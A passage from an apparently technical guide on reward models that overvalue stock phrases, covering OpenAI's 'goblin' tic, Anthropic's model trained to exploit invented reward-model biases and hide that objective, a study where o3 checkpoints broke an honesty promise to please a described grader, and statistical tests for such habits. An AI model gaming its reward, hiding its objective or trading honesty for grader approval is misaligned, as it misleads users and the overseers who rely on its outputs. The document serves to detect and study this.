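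After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gave no base rates. A 175% rise could take a word from 1 to 2.75 in every 100,000 answers, or from 1 to 2.75 in every 100, and only the second would be obvious to an ordinary user. The company did not find the figures alarming at the time.

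A larger rise with GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation, which broke the mentions down by personality. ChatGPT let users choose among several personalities, each with its own system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation). According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, mentions under the "Nerdy" personality had increased by 3,881% since GPT-5.2. They had increased by 737% under "Quirky", 265% under "Friendly" and 64% under the default, and had fallen under "Efficient" and "Professional".

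Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This is evidence against the idea that the models had simply picked up a trend from the internet, which should have spread more evenly. It does not by itself show that the reward caused the mentions, because the Nerdy system prompt told the model to undercut pretension "through playful use of language", and a model could mention goblins more often just by following that instruction.

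To separate the two explanations, OpenAI took outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and compared their rewards with those of other outputs for the same task. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

That last figure is a share of datasets, though many retellings present it as a share of outputs. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes it correctly. An audit of 21 datasets in which 16 leaned towards the creature words would give the same percentage, whether those datasets held hundreds of outputs or millions. The figure doesn't measure how often goblins appeared, how often an output with a goblin beat one without, or how much a goblin raised the reward.

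Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that goblins just happened to appear on tasks where every answer scored well. But the outputs can differ by more than one word. An answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the word itself on the score. A counterfactual pair with the goblin swapped for a plain noun would isolate that effect. OpenAI nonetheless concluded that it had unknowingly given especially high rewards to creature metaphors.

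The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins also became more common without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that their rate rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. To illustrate with invented numbers, the rate might rise fivefold in both cases, from 1% to 5% with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.1% without it.

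The formula for the optimal policy doesn't predict this. It treats every prompt separately, so a phrase that earns nothing on a prompt should stay at its old rate there. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely after one system prompt can make it more likely after others. Equal proportional growth would be expected if training raised the word's score inside the network by a similar amount everywhere. Something else in the same training could also have raised both rates, and OpenAI did not report a run without the Nerdy reward, which would have shown whether the reward was responsible. OpenAI says only that the evidence, taken together, suggests transfer.

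The habit also spread through the training data. Developers often reuse a model's own outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. If reward has filled those outputs with goblins, the next model learns to mention goblins by imitation, even where no reward favours them. Any later reinforcement learning then starts from a higher rate of goblin mentions, so the same uplift raises the rate further. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

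The company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding tool, not to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Mother Jones, Wired was the first outlet to report the instruction, one day before OpenAI published its explanation.

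Meanwhile, outsiders tried to work out the cause. A LessWrong post, *goblin mode 24 hours later*, tested five GPT models with short questions, asking each question ten times. When asked what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. The author took this as evidence against the goblin mentions being an artefact of RLHF, and leaned towards explaining them as a state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

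Ten answers per model are too few to reliably detect a rare habit. If a word appears in 1% of answers, ten answers have only a 10% chance of containing it. The questions also gave the models little occasion to show the habit, which was using goblins as metaphors while explaining something else. They were about fantasy, or about animals whose names begin with G. A test for a phrase needs enough prompts of the kind where people have seen it.

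### A model taught about fictional biases

In all three cases the policy learned phrases that had earned reward. A policy might also learn a more general tendency to do whatever its grader is said to reward. Anthropic deliberately built a model with this tendency to study it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), began by inventing 52 biases of reward models. Two of these are that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

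The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 522,670 synthetic documents, such as paper abstracts and company memos, that described these biases as the findings of an Oxford study. The documents made clear that users did not share the preferences. The team then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on 47 of the biases. It held out the other five by removing from the fine-tuning data any conversation in which one of them could have applied. One held-out bias favoured Spanish answers that mention a colour, and another favoured following a poem with extra rhymes about writing it.

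The original Haiku model happened to follow the held-out biases in 17% of the answers where they could apply. The rate rose to 20% after training on the documents, 34% after fine-tuning, and 45% after reinforcement learning, although the rewards had never directly reinforced these five biases. When the team repeated the training without the documents, the model showed both the rewarded and unrewarded biases much less, which indicates that the earlier model was drawing on what it had read about reward models.

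Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing how it had been made. The three teams with access to its training data found the documents and worked out the cause, the fastest in 90 minutes. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, saw many strange habits but failed to work out their cause in more than 70 researcher-hours. The model's trainers had taught it to conceal its objective, which made the task harder than tracing an ordinary tic.

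In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues published *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents, then used DPO on pairs of high-reward and low-reward answers. This model also acted on held-out biases more often after training. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-reward answers alone had the opposite effect. The team suspects that its filter let through some answers in which a held-out bias could have applied but didn't, so imitating them taught the model to ignore that bias. DPO would be less affected because it learns from the difference between two answers, and both would ignore the bias.

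The two models differed more on biases first described in a prompt. Both teams showed their model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favour some feature, such as a certain word, and then asked it about an unrelated article. The Haiku model used the favoured feature more when the article attributed the preference to reward models than when it attributed it to others, such as mathematicians, and this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. Sheshadri and colleagues saw only a small increase in Llama, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. The evidence on newly described biases therefore comes mostly from one model family, whereas both families support the result for held-out biases.

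Researchers can use a constructed model to show that a behaviour is possible and, because they know the cause, to test whether an investigator's methods find it. They can't use it to estimate how often ordinary training produces the behaviour. In this experiment, the documents stated the grader's preferences explicitly, which real training data may never do. The reward was also artificial. Because real reward models penalise answers that follow the 47 biases, another language model checked each answer for them and awarded points. The policy therefore learned to act on a description of a reward model's flaws rather than to exploit flaws in a real one.

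In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues reported evidence from a more ordinary training run in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied checkpoints that OpenAI had saved while training o3 with reinforcement learning for capability, without safety training. They made two copies of a checkpoint and fine-tuned them on documents that described opposite grader preferences. If the copies then behave differently, the checkpoint is sensitive to the grader's described preferences.

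In one coding task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. Sensitivity to the grader also tended to grow during training for trivial matters of coding style, such as double quotation marks, which are about the nearest equivalent in code to a stock phrase. The descriptions of the grader were again artificial, but the growing tendency to follow them came from a real training run. The mean shift towards the grader's preference, measured the same way, was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has released, and 86 points in a version trained to hack its reward. Højmark and colleagues tested coding and alignment tasks rather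 than stock phrases in conversation, so how much of the phrase gaming in chatbots works this way is still unknown.

### Common ground and differences in harm

The three companies were each rewarding a reasonable aim: kindness towards a user who asks an offensive question, replies that people like, and playful language in a playful persona. In each case, the phrase was an easily produced sign of the aim, and people noticed the habit by reading or using the model. The heart count in Meta's live test went up, and OpenAI says that its goblins, unlike most bugs, did not show up as a collapsing evaluation or a spike in a training metric.

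None of the three accounts supports every claim needed to fully establish phrase gaming. Anthropic's shows that the policy had a habit, and little else. Meta's reports the phrase's frequency, a plausible source in the data and a drop in helpfulness, but does not test how much the phrase itself raised the reward. OpenAI's reports the frequency and compares rewards, but does not measure whether the answers got worse. Many of GPT-5.4's answers, including those that mentioned goblins, may have been better than its predecessors' answers.

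The harm ranged from annoying users to failing to help them. A goblin in an explanation of ovens leaves the explanation intact, and the main harm is that readers tire of the goblins. Misplaced reassurance can make a serious answer sound canned. Meta's farewells did more damage to individual conversations, because a user who says hello and gets a goodbye has received no help.

The worst recorded habits are in the constructed model, whose fictional graders also penalised advice to see a doctor. A model that follows this preference leaves out advice that a sick person may need. A search for phrases that have become more common won't find that omission, so a tester also has to look for useful phrases that have become rarer.

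## Counting phrases in preference data and model outputs

Counting is the easiest check for phrase gaming to run because it needs only text, not access to the reward model. A program counts how often each phrase occurs in two collections of responses, and a tester ranks the phrases by the difference. The two ends of the ranking show which phrases have become more common and which have become rarer, such as advice to see a doctor that a model has stopped giving.

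Before training, the tester compares how often phrases appear in the chosen and rejected responses in the preference data. If a phrase is much more common in chosen responses, the reward model may learn to overvalue it. During training, the tester gives a fixed set of prompts to the reference model and to successive checkpoints (saved copies of the policy), then compares phrase counts in each checkpoint's answers with those in the reference model's. The system prompt and sampling settings have to stay the same, because changing them could also change the counts.

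### Ranking by log-odds ratio

The program lists every n-gram (a run of n consecutive words), typically for n from one to five, and counts the responses that contain it. It counts responses rather than occurrences so that one answer that repeats a phrase twenty times doesn't dominate the result. Punctuation should stay in the text, since an ellipsis or an exclamation mark can also raise the reward.

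Suppose $a$ of the $A$ checkpoint answers contain an n-gram, and $b$ of the $B$ reference answers do. The smoothed log-odds ratio is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a+s}{A-a+s} - \ln\frac{b+s}{B-b+s}$$

The small constant $s$, usually 0.5, keeps the result finite when one collection lacks the n-gram. A value of zero means that the n-gram is equally common in both, and $e^{\delta}$ is the factor by which its odds have changed. For preference data, $a$ and $b$ are the counts in chosen and rejected responses. The approximate standard error is

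$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{a+s}+\frac{1}{A-a+s}+\frac{1}{b+s}+\frac{1}{B-b+s}}$$

and $z = \delta/\mathrm{SE}$ compares the change with its random error.

The counts in this example are invented. The reference model and a checkpoint have each answered the same 1,000 prompts once.

| Phrase | Reference answers | Checkpoint answers | δ | Odds multiplied by | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a gentle reminder" | 0 | 4 | 2.20 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
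| "I hope this helps" | 10 | 60 | 1.80 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| "for example" | 300 | 350 | 0.23 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

For "I hope this helps", the calculation is ln(60.5/940.5) − ln(10.5/990.5) = −2.744 + 4.547 = 1.803. "A gentle reminder" has the highest log-odds ratio, but its count of four answers could easily be due to chance. Ranking by $z$ alone can overrate very common phrases, because with enough data even a tiny change in their frequency gets a high $z$. A sensible compromise is to drop n-grams with a low $z$ and rank the rest by $\delta$.

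Small prompt sets miss small changes in phrase frequency. If a phrase doubles from 1% to 2% of answers, $z$ is 1.8 with 1,000 prompts but 4.0 with 5,000. The prompts also have to be of a kind that can bring out the habit, unlike those in the small public test for goblins. The tester can see how much of the ranking is noise by comparing two separate samples from the reference model, where every difference is due to chance.

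Differences in answer length can distort the whole list. If the checkpoint writes answers twice as long, most n-grams will appear in more of them. Comparing only the first and last 50 words of each answer reduces this problem and still captures many stock phrases, which are often openings or closings. One phrase also produces several entries, because "hope this", "this helps" and "I hope this helps" all rise together. The tester should therefore merge n-grams that occur in the same answers.

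### What counting finds in preference data

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this kind of search for labelled text. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, writing each as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. Because the patterns are code, they can cover length and layout as well as wording. Fisher's exact test then gives the probability that chance alone would link a pattern to a label at least as strongly as in the data.

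A search over many patterns needs a correction for multiple comparisons. If a tester checks 100,000 n-grams at the usual 5% level, up to about 5,000 will pass even when training has changed nothing. Ravuru and Srivastava use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and accepts all patterns up to that rank. This aims to keep false positives to about 5% of the accepted patterns. They also hold back 30% of the data and keep only the patterns that pass again on it. Similarly, a tester ranking n-grams can pick candidates using half the prompts and confirm them on the other half.

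When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the search with an openly available model on 5,000 examples from another task, it took about half an hour and cost roughly $3.

They applied the method to RewardBench 2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses for testing reward models. The table lists some of the wording patterns they found.

| Subset | Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Responses with the pattern that have this label |
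|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal phrase after a prompt about personal information | Chosen | 161 | 100% |
| Safety | Apologetic wording | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% |
| Maths | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% |
| Maths | "step by step" | Chosen | 3.75 | 50% |
| Focus | "In summary," | Rejected | 4.94 | 92% |

The paper's main text attributes the odds ratio of 161 to apologetic refusals, but the detailed results attribute it to the narrower pattern in the first row. Nearly every response with that pattern is a chosen one, so the exact figure depends on a handful of responses or on how the software handles a count of zero. Annotators may also have chosen these responses because they refused, not because they apologized, since refusing is often the right answer to a request for someone's personal information.

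Ravuru and Srivastava interpret the maths result as showing that a didactic opening is rewarded over correctness, but counts can't establish that. A model that gets more of the problems right may also tend to use that opening. "In summary," may likewise be a sign of length, since long answers are more likely to end with a summary. In the same subset, responses of more than 300 words had an odds ratio of 6.39 for rejection.

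A prompt's topic can also produce an association. In a subset called Ties, the names of the Harry Potter school houses had an odds ratio of 3.6 for being chosen, which Ravuru and Srivastava dismiss as noise from one topic. Those names were presumably the correct answers to a question about the school. A tester can catch such cases by checking whether the association holds across many unrelated prompts.

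A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed. Either the wording there carries no signal, or it carries one that a simple true-or-false test cannot express.

Even a real association may not affect a model trained on the data. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test a reward model on the RewardBench 2 patterns, but they tested ordinary text classifiers on other tasks. Two of these classifiers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of the ten patterns the search selected, the one with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, was the only one that neither classifier relied on. It covered only about 1% of the contradictions.

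In film reviews, words such as "superb" and "stupid" strongly predicted the label. But when a language model rewrote reviews to remove such words and keep the reviews' meaning, the classifier's predicted probabilities moved by less than one percentage point on average. The words reflected the reviewer's opinion, which the classifier could still recognise without them. Similarly, a reward model may score a good refusal about as highly without its stock phrase, so a high odds ratio in preference data only identifies a phrase worth testing on the reward model.

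### Comparing rewards within a prompt

Once a phrase is under suspicion, the tester can check whether answers that contain it earn more reward. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. For every prompt with both kinds of answer, the tester subtracts the mean reward of those without the phrase from the mean reward of those with it, then averages over the $K$ such prompts:

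$$\Delta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(\bar r_i^{\text{ with}} - \bar r_i^{\text{ without}}\big)$$

OpenAI's goblin audit made a similar comparison between outputs for the same task. The method needs prompts that have answers both with and without the phrase. If the phrase is rare, this requires many answers per prompt. Once the phrase appears in nearly every answer, few prompts have both kinds, so an earlier checkpoint is more informative.

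Pooling all the answers and ignoring the prompts can give the wrong result. In this invented example, a policy has written 100 answers about cooking and 100 about tax.

| Topic | Answers with phrase | Their mean reward | Answers without phrase | Their mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 80 | 1.9 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Tax | 20 | 0.4 | 80 | 0.5 |
| Pooled | 100 | 1.6 | 100 | 0.8 |

Within each topic, answers with the phrase score 0.1 lower than answers without it. In the pooled data they score 0.8 higher, because most of them are about cooking and cooking answers get higher scores. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

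A reward model's scores may not be comparable across prompts, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences within a prompt. Training therefore doesn't ensure that a score of 2 means the same for a cooking answer as for a tax answer.

The within-prompt difference is still only a correlation, because the answers differ in more than the phrase. A policy might write "I hope this helps!" mainly after complete answers and omit it when it runs out of space or refuses, so the reward model could be scoring completeness rather than the phrase. The quality of the surrounding answer can even outweigh a negative uplift, as it did for the word "AI" in Hahm and colleagues' experiments. Comparing answers of similar length removes one alternative explanation, but isolating the phrase's own effect requires counterfactual pairs.

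A helpful phrase, such as advice on when to call a doctor about a fever, can pass both checks, rising in the ranking and appearing in answers that get more reward than other answers to the same prompt. Useful advice should appear mostly where readers need it, so a phrase that spreads to answers about recipes and tax returns is more suspect. The tester still has to read some of the answers, because frequency doesn't measure how a phrase affects a reader.

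### Habits that exact matching misses

N-gram counts treat "I hope this helps", "Hope that helps!" and "Let me know if this was useful" as unrelated. Suppose ten such variants each rise from 2 to 6 answers in 1,000. Each has a $z$ of only 1.3, so the tester would discard all ten. If no answer contains more than one variant, the whole family rises from 20 to 60 answers, with a $z$ of 4.3. Single words can also form families, as "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" did in OpenAI's models. Once someone notices a family, they can search for all its members and count them as one feature.

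A language model can help spot patterns in outputs. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained policies using preference data that a lie detector had helped to label. To check for reward hacking, they gave batches of the policies' answers to GPT-4o. It gave each batch two scores from 0 to 1, one for odd text, such as repeated tokens, and one for templates, such as identical openings. It also summarised the patterns across the answers.

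The clearest case was Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen model in the study. Nearly all its answers opened with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and later changed direction with "However". The Llama models showed milder patterns, including opening with "Certainly" and ending with offers of more information.

Many of the "Unfortunately" answers were truthful, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a style that earned high reward whatever the content. The opening may also come from the training task. Each prompt contained sensitive information, often bad news, that a deceptive answer would hide, so "Unfortunately, I must disclose" is a natural way to start an honest one. Comparing the rewards of truthful answers with and without the opening would help distinguish the two explanations.

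The scores are harder to interpret than the summary. Most were below 0.35, and they tended to fall as models grew. But the overall score averages the two scales, so a policy with severe templating and no odd text would score only 0.5. Such a reader is probably best used to name suspect patterns, which a program can then count in every answer from both the policy and the reference model.

A repetition score measures how often a model reuses word sequences, and computing it doesn't require a list of suspected phrases. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, a small model's repetition score rose during training on a fixed rubric, and some of its stories contained stray non-English tokens. Its reward rose steadily over training, but its win rate against the starting model did not consistently improve.

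The same paper's method compares answers in pairs and adds the rubric's criteria one at a time. It lowered the repetition score from 11.51 to 7.52, and human annotators preferred the resulting stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. An AI judge still preferred the more repetitive model to the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons on one fiction benchmark, so more repetition doesn't necessarily mean worse stories overall. A single repetition score also can't identify the phrases responsible for it.

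A more distant relative of counting looks for unusual responses inside the reward model. Before a reward model produces a score, it converts the response into a list of numbers called a representation. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model called InfoRM, whose training encourages this representation to keep what predicts preference and discard the rest. They take the representations of the reference model's responses and compute their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the numbers vary together. For a response from the trained policy with representation $s$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

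$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)$$

In one dimension, $d^2$ is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. If the reference representations follow a normal distribution, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives each response a p-value. The monitoring statistic is the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01, which should be about 1% for an unchanged policy if the normality assumption holds. Miao and colleagues discard extreme reference responses to make that assumption more plausible. This can raise the baseline above 1%, so fresh answers from the reference model are a safer comparison.

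They tested the method on four language models and fifteen datasets. GPT-4 labelled responses as reward-hacked if they showed signs such as excessive caution, irrelevance or repetitive text. These responses lay much further from the reference responses than the policy's normal answers. When the team trained policies on a standard reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The policies' win rates also fell late in training, which suggests that developers could use the share of outliers to decide when to stop training.

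The method has limits as a detector of phrase gaming. In a standard reward model's representations, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, so a team would need InfoRM or something similar. GPT-4's criteria also describe conspicuous failures, and a sound answer with one extra pleasantry may fall well within the normal range, even if every answer ends with the same pleasantry. The statistic flags whole responses, so a tester who wants to find the phrase behind a rise still has to compare n-grams in the flagged responses with those in the rest.

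## Testing whether a reward model pays for a given phrase

Counting can show that a phrase has spread and that answers containing it get high rewards, but those answers may score well for other reasons. A tester can isolate the phrase's effect by scoring the same answer with and without it. This requires the reward model's scores but no training, so a developer can run the test before fine-tuning starts.

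### Building the pairs

The simplest way to make a counterfactual pair is insertion. A program adds "I hope this helps!" to the end of answers that lack it and changes nothing else. Deletion removes the phrase from answers that already contain it, so the test covers the places where the policy uses it.

*DynaCF* (2026) applies a form of deletion to preference data. It neutralises surface features of the chosen response, such as template-like expressions, and leaves the prompt and the rejected response unchanged. The chosen response's lead over the rejected one changes from $m = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$ to $m' = r(x,y_c') - r(x,y_r)$, where $y_c'$ is the edited response. The rejected response's score cancels out of $m - m'$, so the change in the lead equals the uplift. Suppose the chosen response scores 1.7 with a pleasantry and 1.2 without it, and the rejected response scores 1.4. The lead falls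 from +0.3 to −0.2, so the reward model ranked this pair correctly only because of the pleasantry. *DynaCF* counts such flips and records the absolute size of the change, but a tester looking for overvalued phrases also needs the sign, which shows whether the phrase raised or lowered the score.

Other features can only be added or removed by rewriting the text, which a language model can do. Deleting "goblins" from "filthy little goblins" leaves a broken sentence, and no fixed string can add the "polished or prestigious language" that *RewardExplainer* (2026) lists as a possible way to game one reward model. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) told their rewriting models to make the smallest change that adds the feature and to keep the length, style and tone. They also told the models to leave any mistakes in place, because correcting one could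 raise the score for a reason unrelated to the feature.

### Uplift and what the phrase is worth

Wang and colleagues define a bias using two quantities. Let $y_1$ be the version of an answer with an attribute $A$, such as a stock phrase, and $y_0$ the version without it. Then

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big], \qquad J(A) = P(\text{the judge picks } y_1 \text{ over } y_0)$$

The bias strength $R(A)$ is the mean uplift over many prompts and answers. The win rate $J(A)$ is how often a judge prefers the version with the attribute. The attribute counts as a bias if $R(A)$ is above 0 and $J(A)$ is below 0.5, meaning that the reward model raises the score for an attribute that tends to make answers worse in the judge's view. Without the judge, the test would also flag useful sentences, such as advice on when to call a doctor.

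Sometimes the judge has no preference about a phrase that the reward model favors. Wang and colleagues used three different rewriting models to add "Hope this helps!" to the end of answers about Python bugs, then scored the answers with Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model. The phrase raised the scores by an average of 0.96, 0.93 and 0.88. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave the version with the phrase a win rate of 0.50 each time, with a confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.56. Three identical results suggest that the judge treated most pairs as ties. The phrase therefore doesn't meet their definition of a bias, because the judge didn't rate the answers with it as worse.

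An even split from the judge still meets the requirement for phrase gaming. An uplift of about 0.9 predicts that 71 or 72 annotators in 100 would choose the version with the phrase, but the judge chooses each version equally often. A policy that learned to end its Python answers with the phrase would gain almost a point of reward without improving them. The even split therefore shows that the reward model overvalues the phrase, though a single use does little harm.

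A more general measure compares the uplift with the one that the judge's votes would justify:

$$\text{excess uplift} = R(A) - \ln\frac{J(A)}{1-J(A)}$$

For "Hope this helps!", the second term is zero, so the whole uplift is excess. Even a win rate of 0.56, the top of the judge's interval, would justify an uplift of only 0.24. The measure also catches phrases that readers like somewhat but the reward model scores far too highly. If a judge picks the version with the phrase 70% of the time, an uplift of 0.85 is justified, but an uplift of 2 is too high. The definition by Wang and colleagues would flag neither.

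### A worked example

In this invented test, a tester adds a phrase to 200 answers, each to a different prompt, and scores both versions. The mean uplift is 0.40 and the standard deviation of the 200 uplifts is 1.0. The standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1.0}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.07$$

so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 0.54, and the mean is more than five standard errors above zero. The phrase doesn't help every answer. If the uplifts follow a normal distribution, it lowers the score of about a third of them.

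Pairing makes the test precise. Suppose scores vary from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 2. If the tester had compared 200 answers that contain the phrase with 200 unrelated answers that lack it, the standard error would have been 0.20, and an uplift of 0.40 would barely have stood out from chance. A smaller uplift, such as 0.05, needs 1,600 pairs to reach two standard errors and about twice as many to be detected reliably. An uplift that small can matter when the KL penalty is weak, and scoring a few thousand short answers takes little compute.

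The Bradley-Terry formula then converts the uplift of 0.40 into a predicted preference of 60%, with an interval from 56% to 63%. Applying the formula to each pair and averaging the results gives about 58%, because very large uplifts add little to a preference that is already near 100%. Suppose blind annotators judge the same 200 pairs and choose the version with the phrase 100 times. Their rate of 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so it is much less precise than the reward model's estimate. The excess uplift is 0.40, with a combined standard error of about 0.16. This is fairly good evidence that the reward model overvalues the phrase, but a careful tester would collect more votes.

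The conversion assumes that the developer trained the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and hasn't rescaled its scores since. Different reward models can score on very different scales. In the examples in *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), one reward model gives film reviews scores such as −7.6 and −5.6, while another, ArmoRM, scores most answers between about 0.04 and 0.18. An uplift of 0.40 would be modest on the first model's scale but larger than almost any real difference on ArmoRM's.

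To compare reward models, the tester can divide the uplift by the reward model's own spread of scores. *DARC* (2026) rescales each score using the other answers to the same prompt:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y) - \bar r(x)}{s(x)}$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the mean score of those answers and $s(x)$ is their standard deviation. The mean cancels out of an uplift, so only the division matters. If the standard deviation is 2, an uplift of 0.40 is 0.2 standard deviations. A second reward model with an uplift of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.5 pays twice as much for the phrase, relative to everything else it scores. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) instead rescales each model's scores so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This is simpler, but one freak score can stretch the whole scale. The spread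 within a prompt also suits the purpose better, because during training an answer with the phrase competes against other answers to the same prompt.

### Controls

To control for length, the tester repeats the test with a neutral sentence of the same length, such as "That is the method." If the pleasantry adds 0.40 and the neutral sentence adds 0.25 to the same answers, the wording accounts for only 0.15. *Reward Auditor* (2025) includes a cruder test, which adds a random, meaningless username to the end of the user's instruction. This should not change the ranking of the answers.

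The phrase's position can also affect the score. If a tester only adds the phrase at the end, a higher score may reflect a preference for answers that end politely, whatever the wording. Testing the phrase at the start, between paragraphs and at the end separates these effects, though the phrase will look unnatural in some positions, which may lower the score there.

Testing paraphrases shows whether the exact words or the sentiment raises the score. If "Hope that's useful!" raises it as much as "I hope this helps!", other phrases could replace any single phrase removed from the policy's answers. The tester also needs to know how much the score changes when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. *reWordBench* (2025) altered reward models' inputs in ways that preserved their meaning or correct ranking, and the accuracy of leading reward models sometimes fell well below chance.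 The tester can therefore get a useful baseline by rewording a plain sentence elsewhere in the answer and recording the change in score.

The base answers should include both weak and strong ones. If the pleasantry raises a wrong answer's score more than a right one's, the wrong answer can rank first. Strong answers matter because, when $\beta$ is small, a phrase that helps only the highest-scoring answers can still become common.

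Testing on separate topics may matter most. Wang and colleagues found an odd attribute in their search, triple spaces between words, and then tested it on 20 topics. The table gives some of the results.

| Topic of the prompts | Mean uplift from triple spaces |
|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | +2.37 |
| The model's own consciousness | +2.31 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 |
| How-to guides for everyday tasks | +0.25 |
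| School maths problems | −1.42 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 |

The uplift from triple spaces was positive for 13 topics and negative for seven, with an average of only 0.07 over all 20. Pooling the topics would have shown almost no effect, and testing only Python prompts would have suggested that the reward model penalises triple spaces.

### Checking a rewriter's work

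A language model that rewrites an answer may change more than its instructions allow, unlike a program that inserts a fixed string. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast as rewriters and checked the rewrites in several ways.

The fidelity check measures how often the rewrites have the intended attribute. GPT-5 mini found "Hope this helps!" at the end of none of the original Python answers and 99.7% of the rewritten ones. For 16 of the 17 attributes in their final list, at least 91.8% of rewrites had the attribute; for long, multi-sentence bullet points, 77.3% did. To save money, they used the original answer as the version without the attribute. This works well when few originals have the attribute, but one of the 17 attributes was already present in a third of them. Rewriting an answer that already has the attribute adds little, so the measured uplift is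 probably too low.

Comparing the results from different rewriters helps to detect unintended changes. The uplifts on individual answers correlated at a little over 0.5 between any two rewriters, so the results matched much more closely in direction than in exact size. The average uplift for "Hope this helps!" was nearly the same with every rewriter, but for the long bullet points it was +6.37 with GPT-5 mini, +0.27 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and +0.99 with Grok 4.1 Fast. A tester who had used only GPT-5 mini would have reported a very large effect that probably came mostly from other changes to the text.

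Wang and colleagues therefore require evidence from at least two of the three rewriters. They double the middle of the three p-values, then multiply by 17 to correct for the number of attributes. The long bullet points failed this test on the reward side.

They also asked GPT-5 mini to rate, from 1 to 10, how close each pair came to differing only in the attribute. At least 95% of each rewriter's pairs scored 9 or 10, although GPT-5 mini was rating some of its own work. In another check, a language model guessed from each pair which attribute the rewriter had added, and a second model rated 93% of the guesses as essentially right. These results suggest that most pairs are sound, but the disagreement over bullet points suggests that one attribute can have a serious problem even when the average rating is high.

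### Rewriting twice

Agreement between rewriters can't reveal an error that all of them make. Most language models, for example, will correct spelling even when the instructions say to change nothing else. Reber and colleagues devised RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) to cancel such errors. It compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, so that both texts have passed through the rewriter.

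Let $\mathrm{Re}_1$ be an instruction to add the attribute and $\mathrm{Re}_0$ an instruction to remove it. For an answer $y$ that has the attribute, the estimated uplift is

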